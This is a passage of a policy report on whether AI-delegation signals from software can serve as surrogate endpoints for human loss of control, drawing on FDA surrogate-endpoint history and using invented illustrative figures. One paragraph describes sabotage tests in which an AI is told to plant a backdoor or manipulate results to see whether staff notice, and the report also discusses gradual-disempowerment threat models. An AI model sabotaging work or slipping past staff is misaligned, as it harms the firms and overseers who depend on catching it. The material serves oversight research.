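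where ψ is positive. A system with 60% of the tasks gains 0.6ψ each period, and a rival with 20% gains 0.2ψ. The leader therefore pulls further ahead, which wins it more tasks. The equation leaves out diminishing returns, so it probably exaggerates, but data from use do help suppliers improve their products.

The same paper describes how delegation grows through small steps that each look sensible. A firm automates recommendations and then low-risk actions, gives the system more tools, and then lets it handle exceptions, a sequence that is not specific to software.

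The pressures on firms to delegate work to AI extend beyond any one sector. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas each new human expert takes years to train. Employers also face wage, safety and tax rules for human workers, few of which have equivalents for AI. The pressure most relevant to an early signal may be what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, once they expect AI to take over the work. If students see what happened to programmers and decide against accountancy, accounting firms could start to lose the people who understand the work before delegating much of it to AI.

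Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a loss of human control over the economy, culture or the state can lead to a loss of control over the others. They reason that influence between these systems works as well for bad ends as for good ones. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to shape both policy and public attitudes. Attempts to repair one system can also create problems in another. A state that supports people who no longer earn gains leverage over them, and if it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it also gains power over how they understand the world. The incentive to replace people with AI acts on each system separately, so all three may be weakening just when each needs support from the others.

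Writers who accept this picture disagree about where the trouble starts. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, which distorts politics. Politics then distorts economic regulation, and looser regulation speeds up the adoption of AI. If so, a signal from software would appear late in the process. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the feedback and finds that human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Because the model assumes that losses in one system deepen losses in the others, it can illustrate such a spiral but isn't evidence that one exists.

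Even if all these arguments are right, they support the software signal as a leading indicator more than as a surrogate. Shared suppliers and shared pressures are common causes, which could make software and the rest of the economy move together without software affecting the other sectors. In that case, a rule that reduced delegation only in software would not change the other sectors. Mutual reinforcement does provide a causal route, for example if software companies that regain human control also lobby less against oversight elsewhere, but that effect might be small. If the rule applied to every sector and researchers merely measured it in software first, they would instead need evidence that firms elsewhere respond to the rule in the same way.

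### Reasons to expect a different one

Software is unusually easy to check because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, and a computer can run the tests thousands of times. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on easily checked tasks and how well it does on open-ended ones, where nobody can write down the criteria for success in advance.

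They rely partly on an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). AI agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each of two research questions taken from unpublished papers. Those papers' authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and responded to criticism by adding caveats. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

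The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may already be narrower. The experiment is still a problem for anyone who wants to extend a signal to other sectors, because the gap appeared within a single sector. If delegation of coding poorly predicts delegation of research judgement in the same laboratory, it may be even worse at predicting delegation in a court.

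A shortage of automatic checks could slow delegation in other sectors, but it could also make each step of delegation more dangerous. Suppose a software firm and a law firm each let AI make 1,000 decisions that no person reviews, and 50 are wrong at each firm. If automatic tests catch 80% of the software errors and 10% of the legal ones, 10 errors get through at the software firm and 45 at the law firm. A regulator who assumed that delegation and loss of control were related in law firms as they are in software would badly underestimate the loss of control.

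The firms that automate first are also unlikely to be typical. Many software companies employ people who can repair an AI tool or build a replacement. An insurer that adopts five years later, because its competitors have, may buy a finished product that nobody on its staff can alter. The opposite bias is also possible, if reckless firms go first and later ones learn from their mistakes.

Law, professional norms and inertia hold back other sectors too. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. In drug development, one of their examples, AI may find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by two of the same writers, classes AI with electricity and the internet.

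Slow adoption doesn't by itself break the second link. If hospitals follow the software industry ten years later, the signal gives more warning. The signal fails if the delay changes the outcome, for instance because a law permanently requires a doctor to make certain decisions. But such laws can be repealed. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want institutional reform, and they count bans on AI legal advice among the obstacles to useful change.

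Jedlička adds that AI may spread at different speeds and under different political regimes, so its path may branch or reverse. He also cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to. Workers and managers in the second sector will have watched the first and will respond to what they expect to happen, so the second sector can't be an independent repetition of the first.

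### What the next sectors could reveal

Some of this disagreement is open to observation, as the next few sectors automate. The comparisons below are hypothetical.

| What to compare | Favours extension | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events in the second and third sectors | The same as in software | Different, or the process stops partway |
| Errors that staff miss at a given level of delegation | Close to what the software data predict | Far more or far fewer |
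| Firms that share an AI supplier | They resemble each other across sectors | They mostly resemble others in their own sector |
| Work that is hard to check | Delegation rises there too | Delegation stalls |
| Politics after early failures | Early sectors win looser rules elsewhere | Other sectors get stricter rules |

The order of events would be the easiest to see. Suppose that after software firms adopt AI agents, people first stop reviewing most decisions, then begin to miss planted errors, and finally can't do the work without AI. If all six possible orders of these events were equally likely, one new sector would match software by chance one time in six, and two independent sectors would both match one time in 36. Two matches would be encouraging, but the evidence would be weaker than it looks, because sectors that buy from the same supplier get the same features at about the same time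 and so aren't fully independent.

The missed errors are a harder test, and a more important one for a surrogate. Two sectors could go through identical stages while the same level of delegation reduced human control four times as much in one as in the other. Researchers would have to write down the software-based prediction before anyone measured the new sector. If staff there missed far more errors than predicted, the extension would have failed, even though the loss of human control was greater than the signal had suggested.

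If other sectors did not follow software, the result would be harder to interpret. Insurers might keep control because insurance is different, or because their regulator saw what happened in software and stepped in. Only the first explanation would be evidence against using the signal as a warning, so researchers would need to record what regulators, unions and managers did in response to the signal, and when.

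## Gathering evidence before the outcome has occurred

Watching more sectors automate would take years, and researchers might still not observe the outcome that matters most. Drug regulators sometimes approve medicines despite a similar gap. Smallpox no longer circulates, so there are no patients to treat, and researchers are not allowed to infect volunteers to test a drug. Other diseases still occur, but so rarely that a trial would have to enrol tens of thousands of people.

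### Evidence from animals

In May 2002, after the anthrax attacks in the United States, the FDA published regulations that let it approve some products based on evidence that they work in animals. This *Animal Rule* covers only products against lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. It applies only when human trials would be unethical, field trials are not feasible, and no other route to approval is open. Companies must still show that the product is safe in people.

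The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* gives four conditions for accepting animal studies as evidence that a product works:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that is a well-characterised model.
- The animal study measures something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
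- Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

Gruber, Rubin and Krause (2023), in *Approaches to demonstrating the effectiveness of filovirus vaccines*, show how the last condition works for the anthrax vaccine BioThrax. Because researchers could not expose people to anthrax, they exposed vaccinated rabbits and monkeys and found the antibody level at which an animal had a 70% chance of survival. They then vaccinated people and counted how many reached that level, which let them infer protection in people from survival in animals.

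Gruber and colleagues say that such a marker needn't cause the protection. It does need to relate to protection in the same way in both species, and it may not. Monkeys produce more antibodies than people do after an Ebola vaccine, so it is uncertain what level would protect a person. This route isn't quick, either. De Moerlooze, Allen and colleagues (2026) report in *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* that BioThrax's manufacturer needed about thirteen years to collect the data and win approval.

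### A drug that worked in monkeys

In July 2018, the FDA approved tecovirimat as the first drug for treating smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980 (FDA, *Medical countermeasure news alert*, 2018). Researchers tested its efficacy in macaques with monkeypox virus instead of people with smallpox. In *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*, the animals inhaled a lethal dose of the virus, and all of them survived if treatment began within five days. When treatment began after six, seven or eight days, survival was 67%, 100% and 50%, probably uneven because the groups were small.

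Trials in patients became possible in 2022, when mpox, the disease that monkeypox virus causes in people, spread around the world. Zucker, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*, randomly assigned 412 adults to tecovirimat (Tpoxx) or a placebo. By day 29, an estimated 83% of patients on the drug had recovered, compared with 84% on placebo. In a trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, skin lesions healed in a median of 7 days on the drug and 8 on placebo, and five patients died in each group, according to CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* counts four placebo-controlled trials, none of which found a benefit.

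These trials did not test the drug against smallpox, so it might still work for its approved use. This is only mildly reassuring, because the monkeys, like the patients, had monkeypox virus. The monkey results should therefore have carried over more easily to mpox patients than to people with smallpox.

Timing may explain the difference. Patients in the trials began treatment an average of six to nine days after their first symptoms, much later than most of the monkeys. In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) infected 32 macaques and started treatment on different days. Treatment from day 2 or day 5 greatly reduced the number of lesions, while treatment from day 9 had little effect. Treatment did not change how quickly lesions healed, whichever day it began, and healing speed was the main outcome in the human trials.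 So the earlier animal studies may have been right that early treatment improves survival, but the human trials tested whether late treatment speeds healing.

The drug's maker, SIGA Technologies, paid for this experiment, and its employees helped design and analyse it. The people who counted lesions knew which monkeys had received the drug. The human evidence for the timing explanation is weak. In the Congolese trial, the hazard ratio for healing was slightly higher, as expected, among patients who started treatment within a week of their first symptoms (1.16) than among those who started later (1.00). But patients were infected before their symptoms began, so even the early starters were treated later in the infection than the monkeys.

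Evidence from animals has also led to good decisions. Because nobody could test the vaccine MVA-BN against smallpox, regulators relied on experiments in which 80% to 100% of vaccinated primates survived exposure to monkeypox virus, and on safety and antibody data from people. De Moerlooze and colleagues report that two doses were 66% to 90% effective against mpox in observational studies during the outbreak. Timothy Wilkin, who worked on Zucker's trial, wrote that the Congolese results "inject a note of caution" into approvals under the Animal Rule, and that rapid field trials may also be needed. Regulators at a workshop in November 2025 took a similar view.

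### Licensing a vaccine on antibodies

Meningococcal C disease can kill within a day or two, but it is too rare for a trial to test a vaccine by counting cases. Three vaccines against it were therefore licensed based on the antibodies they produced. *Vaccines against Meningococcal Diseases* (Pizza, Bekkat-Berkani and Rappuoli, 2020) describes the test, in which laboratory staff mix a person's diluted blood serum with the bacteria and see whether it kills them. The staff also add complement, a set of blood proteins that helps antibodies kill. A person counts as protected if their serum still kills the bacteria when diluted to a quarter if the complement is human, or to an eighth if it is from a rabbit.

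*Conjugate Meningococcal Vaccines Development* traces the first of these thresholds to US military recruits, among whom doctors could compare the antibody levels of those who fell ill with the levels of those who did not. The threshold also made biological sense because the disease develops too fast for the body to make new antibodies, so protection depends on those already in the blood.

Britain began using the vaccines in 1999. *Meningococcal ACWYX conjugate vaccine in 2–29 year-olds in Mali and Gambia* reports that a single dose was 97% effective in teenagers and 92% effective in toddlers over the short term. The benefit was larger than an antibody test could have shown, because vaccinated people also carried the bacteria less often and so infected fewer others. A decade after vaccination began in the Netherlands, the disease had fallen by 93% in unvaccinated age groups.

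Group B meningococci vary more, which makes the surrogate less reliable. The FDA approved Trumenba because 82% of adolescents who received three doses had antibodies that killed all four test strains, compared with under 1% before vaccination. The FDA's *Trumenba (Serogroup B Meningococcal Vaccine) Questions and Answers* says that those four strains were treated as representative on the basis of scientific judgement. Another group B vaccine was 59% to 94% effective in later studies, which used different schedules and methods.

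At the meeting that de Moerlooze and colleagues describe, Phil Krause, who co-wrote the Ebola paper, pointed out that researchers can't find the antibody level that protects people unless some vaccinated people fall ill. If a vaccine works extremely well, hardly anyone does, and the threshold may be impossible to find. Delegation has the same problem while nearly every firm keeps control, because researchers can't learn which level of delegation goes with failure if there are almost no failures.

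Krause also warned of "immunogenicity creep". Companies get new pneumococcal vaccines licensed by showing that antibody responses are not much weaker than with the previous vaccine. If each new version produced 10% less antibody than the last, the fifth would produce 0.9⁴, or 66%, as much as the first, even though every comparison had looked acceptable. Regulators could make the same mistake by approving each new human-review system because it catches nearly as many errors as the one before.

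### What replaces the outcome

Evidence under the Animal Rule comes from outcomes in another species, and evidence for the meningococcal vaccines came from outcomes in other people. In both cases, someone had already seen the disease cause harm. The table applies the Animal Rule's conditions, by analogy, to AI delegation.

| Animal Rule | A possible counterpart for delegation | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
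| A well-understood mechanism | An account of how delegation erodes control and how a rule prevents this | Several accounts fit the same facts |
| More than one species | The same effect in several kinds of organisation | Nobody knows which organisations respond as an economy would |
| An endpoint close to the benefit | Whether staff can correct or run a process without AI | A firm can get outside help, and an economy can't |
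| An effective human dose | An estimate of how strict an economy-wide rule must be | No known marker means the same in a firm and an economy |

The last row is probably the hardest. For BioThrax, researchers could run the same test on rabbit and human blood. There is no equivalent test for a claims department and a country. Evidence from organisations can still show whether a signal tracks control at that smaller scale, and researchers could collect it now in several ways.

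### Failures that already happen

Firms and public agencies sometimes find that they can't run or correct an automated process. Researchers could count these failures if they agreed on a definition. For example, they could count a failure whenever staff try to stop, reverse or take over a process and don't succeed within 24 hours. This would include an agency that takes a week to restart benefit payments by hand, but not one that reverses a bad decision the same afternoon.

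Serious failures may still be too rare for a trial to detect a rule's effect. Suppose 4% of firms have one each year and a rule would cut this to 2%. Researchers would need about 1,140 firms under the rule and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year.

Researchers sometimes study rare infections by causing them deliberately. Robert Read's group gave volunteers enough whooping cough bacteria to colonise the nose in about 80% of them without significant symptoms, then cleared the bacteria with an antibiotic. In 2024 an FDA advisory committee agreed that studies of this kind can help to assess new whooping cough vaccines. The equivalent for AI delegation is to cause a failure deliberately and safely, for example by ordering staff to process a day's claims by hand.

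Chan and colleagues also propose sabotage tests of this type. Researchers instruct an AI to insert a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or manipulate results in an isolated copy of the company's systems, and record how often anyone notices. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the isolation makes the test less realistic, and that an AI that sabotages work on instruction may never do so unprompted. The whooping cough researchers made a similar compromise by studying bacteria in the nose instead of the disease itself.

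The main weakness of using small failures as evidence is that they may not lead to large ones. For example, a hospital that can't run its pharmacy without AI can borrow staff from another hospital. Frequent small failures might even protect a sector by giving people practice at recovering. A firm that has had no failures for ten years might have excellent systems but no staff who remember what to do if those systems stop.

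### Trading and flying

Kulveit and colleagues mention trading as an area where people have already delegated some choices to algorithms, but they give no figures. One well-documented failure occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

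Staff had the authority and the technical means to intervene. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made matters worse. Before the market opened, an automated system had also sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The problem was that staff didn't understand what the system was doing, and a signal based on whether people can overrule a system would not have detected that.

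In an experiment reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse on these mental tasks.

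Sixteen pilots are too few to settle much, and the link with mind-wandering is only a correlation. But the result suggests that one measure of delegation can track some abilities and not others. The share of a flight that the autopilot handles may be a weak indicator of a pilot's manual flying skill and a better one of whether the pilot knows where the aircraft is.

The main weakness of historical cases is selection bias. Investigators wrote a detailed report on Knight because it lost so much money. Firms that caught a similar mistake in the first minute left no such record, so nobody can use the famous disasters to calculate how often a given level of delegation ends in failure. Most of these cases also involved automation that followed fixed rules, and people outside it could investigate and change those rules. Regulators still require pilots to train for failures in simulators. None of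 these cases involves a sector that lost control and could not regain it.

### Rules, outages and weeks without AI

Delegation sometimes changes in one place but not another for reasons largely unrelated to how well people there keep control. Economists call this a natural experiment. Suppose a rule on reviewing AI decisions takes effect in northern hospitals a year before southern ones, and inspectors score each hospital out of 100 on how well its staff work without AI.

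| | North, before | North, after | South, before | South, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that nobody reviews | 40% | 22% | 41% | 38% |
| Score without AI | 52 | 60 | 50 | 54 |

Unreviewed decisions fell by 18 points in the north and 3 in the south, so the rule's estimated effect is a cut of 15 points. Scores on unaided work rose by 8 points in the north and 4 in the south, for an estimated gain of 4. Both estimates assume that without the rule the north would have changed as the south did. That could be false if the north adopted the rule early because of a scandal, since the scandal might have led its hospitals to retrain staff anyway.

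Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of the ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, in which less experienced software developers produced more and better work without the chatbot. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

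These developers evidently could work without ChatGPT, at least for a few weeks in 2023. That is mildly reassuring about control, but at the time the chatbot mostly helped people with code they were writing themselves. The study also measured output, and a developer might finish as much work as before but still be unable to correct a system an AI had built.

Outages remove AI without warning, so staff can't prepare for them. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of how knowledge workers experience going without language models. Diaries can record what people tried and what frustrated them, but an inspector would still have to check whether the work was right. Outages also rarely remove AI alone. A failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted many major online services, so a firm might have struggled that day because it lost its AI or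 because it lost its website.

Scheduling periods without AI gives researchers more control, because they can choose at random which firms switch it off and when, and test the same tasks each time. But switching AI off every month may itself improve staff's skills. Researchers would need a separate test to measure the effect of this practice, because the switch-off is then the intervention.

The main weakness of all these methods is that they can't quickly show what long delegation does to control. A week without AI shows what people can still do, but most of today's staff learned their jobs before AI could do them, so a firm might pass every test until those people retire. To learn the long-term effects, researchers would have to repeat the tests for years and include staff who have never done the work alone.

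Researchers could at least be ready when an opportunity to gather evidence comes. Krause argues that outbreaks can be a good chance to run a trial, although people often see them as a reason to settle for measuring antibodies. In Guinea's Ebola outbreak, researchers randomly assigned groups of patients' contacts to be vaccinated either immediately or after 21 days. From ten days after assignment, nobody vaccinated immediately fell ill, compared with ten people in the delayed groups. To study delegation, researchers could agree with firms on what to record in the next AI outage, and measure the firms' unaided performance now for comparison.

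### Six rule changes

Suppose researchers combine six natural experiments like the one in the northern hospitals, each on a different rule and with comparison organisations that didn't adopt it. All the figures are invented. The signal is the cut in unreviewed decisions, and the outcome is the gain on a 100-point test in which staff run a process without AI.

| Cut in unreviewed decisions (points) | Gain in score | Gain on the fitted line |
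|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 11 | 8.7 |
| 25 | 8 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 15 | 13.4 |

The line is

gain = 0.47 × cut − 0.8,

and the trial-level R², the share of the variation in gains that the line accounts for, is 0.78. That is well above the cut-off of 0.6 that Belin and colleagues used for cancer surrogates, and a press release could easily call the signal validated.

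Six rules are too few to support that. The correlation *r* is 0.886. Fisher's method converts it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 1.40, with a standard error of 1/√(6 − 3) = 0.58.

The 95% interval for z runs from 0.27 to 2.53, which converts to a correlation between 0.26 and 0.99 and an R² between about 0.07 and 0.98. The signal could be nearly useless or nearly perfect for predicting what a rule does. IQWiG's scheme, which requires the lower limit of the correlation to reach 0.85, would class the signal as unclear.

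R² also depends heavily on individual rules. Removing the rule that cut unreviewed decisions by 30 points lowers it to 0.62, while removing the one that cut them by 25 points raises it to 0.89. If the true correlation is about 0.886, a study would typically need 18 rules to bring the lower limit for R² up to 0.5, and 187 to satisfy IQWiG, which is more comparable rules than most regulators will ever have.

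If a new rule cuts unreviewed decisions by 20 points, the predicted gain in staff's ability to work alone is 8.7, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 16.5. For a cut of 10 points, the interval runs from −4.3 to 12.2, so the rule might leave staff less able to work alone. The surrogate threshold effect is about 18 points. For smaller cuts, a regulator can't use the signal to predict a benefit with much confidence. These intervals are too narrow because they ignore the error in measuring each rule's effects.

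The study supports the modest conclusion that, in organisations like these, rules that made larger cuts in unreviewed decisions have tended to improve unaided work more. That would justify further research on the signal and could help a regulator decide which rule to test next. But it would be too weak a basis for choosing between two rules with similar effects on the signal, since the rule with a 25-point cut in the table improved unaided work less than the one with a 20-point cut.

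The study does not show that human review caused the gains. The stricter rules may also have come with more training, in which case a rule that increased review without training might achieve nothing. The test covers control within organisations, so extending the result to the economy would take separate evidence.

### A result that would count against the signal

Before testing more rules, the researchers should publish the line, its prediction intervals and the result that would make them reject the signal. For example, they could plan to study ten new rules that each cut unreviewed decisions by at least 20 points, and agree to reject the signal if two or more of the rules produce gains below their prediction intervals.

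If the line is right, each new rule has a 2.5% chance of falling that low. If the misses were independent, two or more out of ten would fall that low about 2.5% of the time. In practice it would happen somewhat more often, because all ten predictions share any error in the line. If the new rules instead typically do nothing for unaided work, about half of them would leave scores the same or lower, and the researchers would reject the signal about 99% of the time.

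The minimum cut of 20 points prevents researchers from protecting a favourite signal by repeatedly testing it on weak rules. A rule that cuts unreviewed decisions by only 5 points could lower scores by 7 and still lie within its interval, so a hundred such rules could do harm without counting against the signal.

Researchers who see the results first could make a signal look more reliable without meaning to. They might decide, for example, that the 25-point rule was badly enforced and leave it out, which would raise R² from 0.78 to 0.89. Choosing among signals has a similar effect. If researchers test five independent signals that have no real connection with control, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

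A plan made in advance doesn't have to decide everything. The Ebola trial in Guinea missed the statistical threshold its researchers had set beforehand, but regulators licensed the vaccine anyway because several other analyses indicated that it worked. That was a reasonable decision, and everyone could see that it departed from the plan.

If their signal fails, the delegation researchers might also have a good explanation, such as that the new rules came too late, after the experienced staff had left. Tecovirimat's defenders make a similar argument about patients who started treatment late, and they may be right. But they offered that explanation after the trials had failed, so it needs its own trial in patients who start early. The delegation researchers would likewise need to test theirs on new rules in firms that still have experienced staff, after writing down what result would refute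 it.

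## How much evidence each use of a signal requires

A signal that has not yet passed such a test may still be good enough for choosing which firm an inspector visits first, but it would be a poor reason to keep an expensive rule for ten years. US drug regulators handle a similar problem by grading surrogates, and each grade can support different decisions.

### Three grades of surrogate

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines the grades.

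| Grade | Evidence | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still studying whether it predicts benefit | More research |
| Reasonably likely | Strong biological or epidemiological reasons to expect it to predict benefit, but too few clinical data to be sure | Accelerated approval, with further trials to follow |
| Validated | A clear mechanism, and strong clinical evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit | Full approval without direct proof of that benefit |

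A measurement has a grade only in a particular context of use. In his talk at the Institute of Medicine, Fleming gave the example of viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. If a drug makes the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150, it will probably also reduce AIDS-related illness and death. Fleming thought it was much harder to say whether the same result would predict the long-term health of newly infected people.

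Validating a surrogate endpoint usually takes several randomised trials, but hepatitis C is an exception. On the basis of many observational studies, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group counts the absence of the virus 12 weeks after treatment as a validated surrogate. This is reasonable because doctors regard such patients as cured of the infection, whereas low delegation to AI does not prove that humans are in control.

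The grades are also less orderly in practice than in the table. *From Survival to Significance*, Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, calls the path from one grade to the next unclear. It gives the example of decline in kidney filtration, which the FDA has accepted only in selected settings even though it predicts treatments' effects on kidney failure very well. Progression-free survival in cancer is used much more widely, despite its weaker link with overall survival.

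### What accelerated approval accepts and what it leaves for later

The FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases in 1992, when people with HIV were dying while they waited for trials to finish. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, or on an early clinical outcome such as a delay in premature birth. It must then run further trials to confirm the benefit that matters, such as the child's later health. By law, the FDA must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist, so it can accept more uncertainty when waiting would do more harm.

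The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) describes two risks. Patients may take a drug that turns out not to help them, and the early trials are often too small or short to reveal rare or delayed harms. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses within a year. Doctors later linked it to a rare, serious brain infection. Fleming argued that proof of a lasting benefit, such as fewer patients in wheelchairs, would have made it easier to decide whether the drug was still worth taking.

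The programme has had important successes, including early HIV drugs and the leukaemia drug imatinib. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half of them became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. Some trials for the other half were still running, so not all of those drugs had failed.

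In 2022 government inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that had missed their original completion dates. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require companies to start these trials before approval. An early start matters because a placebo trial is harder to run once patients can get the drug without joining it. Congress also gave the FDA a faster way to withdraw drugs, and companies must now report their trials' progress about every 180 days. Under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, a trial normally counts as underway only if it has begun to enrol patients and is likely to finish by a suitable date. The guidance allows exceptions, for example when the trial has to wait for an outbreak that hasn't happened yet.

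### When confirmation fails

In February 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin), combined with chemotherapy, for advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, adding the drug had increased the median time before the cancer progressed from about 6 months to about 12, but patients did not live significantly longer. Later trials found a much smaller delay in progression and, as the Institute for Progress notes, no effect on survival. In December 2010 the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval. The manufacturer contested this, and the approval lasted until November 2011.

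The surrogate predicted survival poorly, and the first trial had also overestimated the drug's effect on the surrogate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees thought that a large effect on the surrogate makes confirmation more likely. That is probably true on average, but the bevacizumab case shows that one impressive trial is not enough. The drug lost its approval only for breast cancer and kept it for other uses, including advanced colorectal cancer, where progression-free survival is a much better surrogate.

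Many drugs stay on the market without confirmation that they help patients. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency's scientific staff had advised against approval. *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says the FDA then approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and that no completed study had confirmed a benefit. The Institute for Progress adds that cancer drugs typically stay on sale even when later trials fail to show longer survival.

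### How well the surrogates in use have been tested

The FDA used surrogates to approve 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate, so they did not carry accelerated approval's requirement to confirm the benefit.

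Many of these surrogates have little published evidence behind them. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that linked treatments' effects on the surrogate to their effects on patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had consistently strong associations. In cancer, FAS reports that just one of 15 validation studies by the FDA found a strong correlation with overall survival.

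A missing meta-analysis doesn't show that a surrogate is bad. FDA officials say they also consider biological evidence and the agency's own analyses of trial data. But some of this isn't public, so outsiders can't check the decision. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* is meant to help companies plan their trials, but FAS objects that its more than 200 entries don't include the strength of the evidence. Companies may therefore treat a surrogate as sound because an earlier company used it.

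### FDA changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently moved both to recheck surrogates it accepted in the past and to qualify new ones. In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said that it would compare the surrogates behind past accelerated approvals with clinical outcomes, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). In December the FDA finished qualifying hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint. Qualification took 12 years, although past trials had already collected the data. The Institute for Progress counts only four more surrogates moving through the same programme.

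The FDA has promised more flexibility for rare diseases. It introduced principles for judging evidence on diseases with very few patients and a known genetic cause. *FDA Launches Framework for Accelerating Development of Individualized Therapies for Ultra-Rare Diseases* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2026) announced draft guidance on individualised treatments. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the agency announced a broader plan for flexible reviews in October 2026.

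The FDA's decisions have been harder to predict. Citeline's *Mixed messages from FDA* reports that early in 2026 the agency rejected a treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, partly because the company relied on a surrogate. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports a retreat from policies that Marty Makary announced as commissioner.

These rare-disease policies are a poor model for delegation, because a known genetic defect gives researchers a specific cause to treat.

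### A ladder for delegation signals

The working group calls a measurement *fit for purpose* when researchers have validated it well enough for its proposed use. By analogy, this report ranks the uses of delegation signals by how much evidence each requires.

| Use of the signal | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing attention | A few hours of an official's time | The signal has tended to rise before firms lose control |
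| Starting an investigation | An unnecessary inspection | Lead time, missed cases and false alarms, measured in similar firms |
| Triggering a temporary rule | Months of unnecessary costs for firms | A reliable probability of loss of control, checked on new firms, with enough lead time to act |
| Judging whether a rule worked | Keeping a useless or harmful rule | Surrogacy: across many rules, effects on the signal predict effects on control |

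For the first three uses, the signal only has to predict the outcome. Doctors adjust pneumonia treatment according to the patient's temperature, and Fleming lists this among the uncontroversial uses of a marker that only correlates with the outcome. But before imposing a temporary rule, a regulator also needs separate evidence that the rule helps.

Only the last use requires showing that the signal is a valid surrogate. Until researchers have shown this, a regulator could provisionally keep a rule that lowers the signal, provided the signal is reasonably likely to be a surrogate and direct tests of control are already underway, much as the FDA provisionally approves some drugs.

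### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a regulator flags every insurer that leaves more than 60% of its claims unreviewed, but imposes no rule as a result. Two years later, inspectors test whether each insurer can still correct its AI's decisions and operate without the AI. The figures are invented.

| | Lost control | Kept control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 850 | 860 |

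The signal missed 10 of the 50 insurers that lost control (20%) and raised a false alarm for 100 of the 950 that kept it (11%). Suppose the median lead time was nine months. That is long enough for most of the flagged insurers if training claims staff takes four months, but too short for most if it takes a year.

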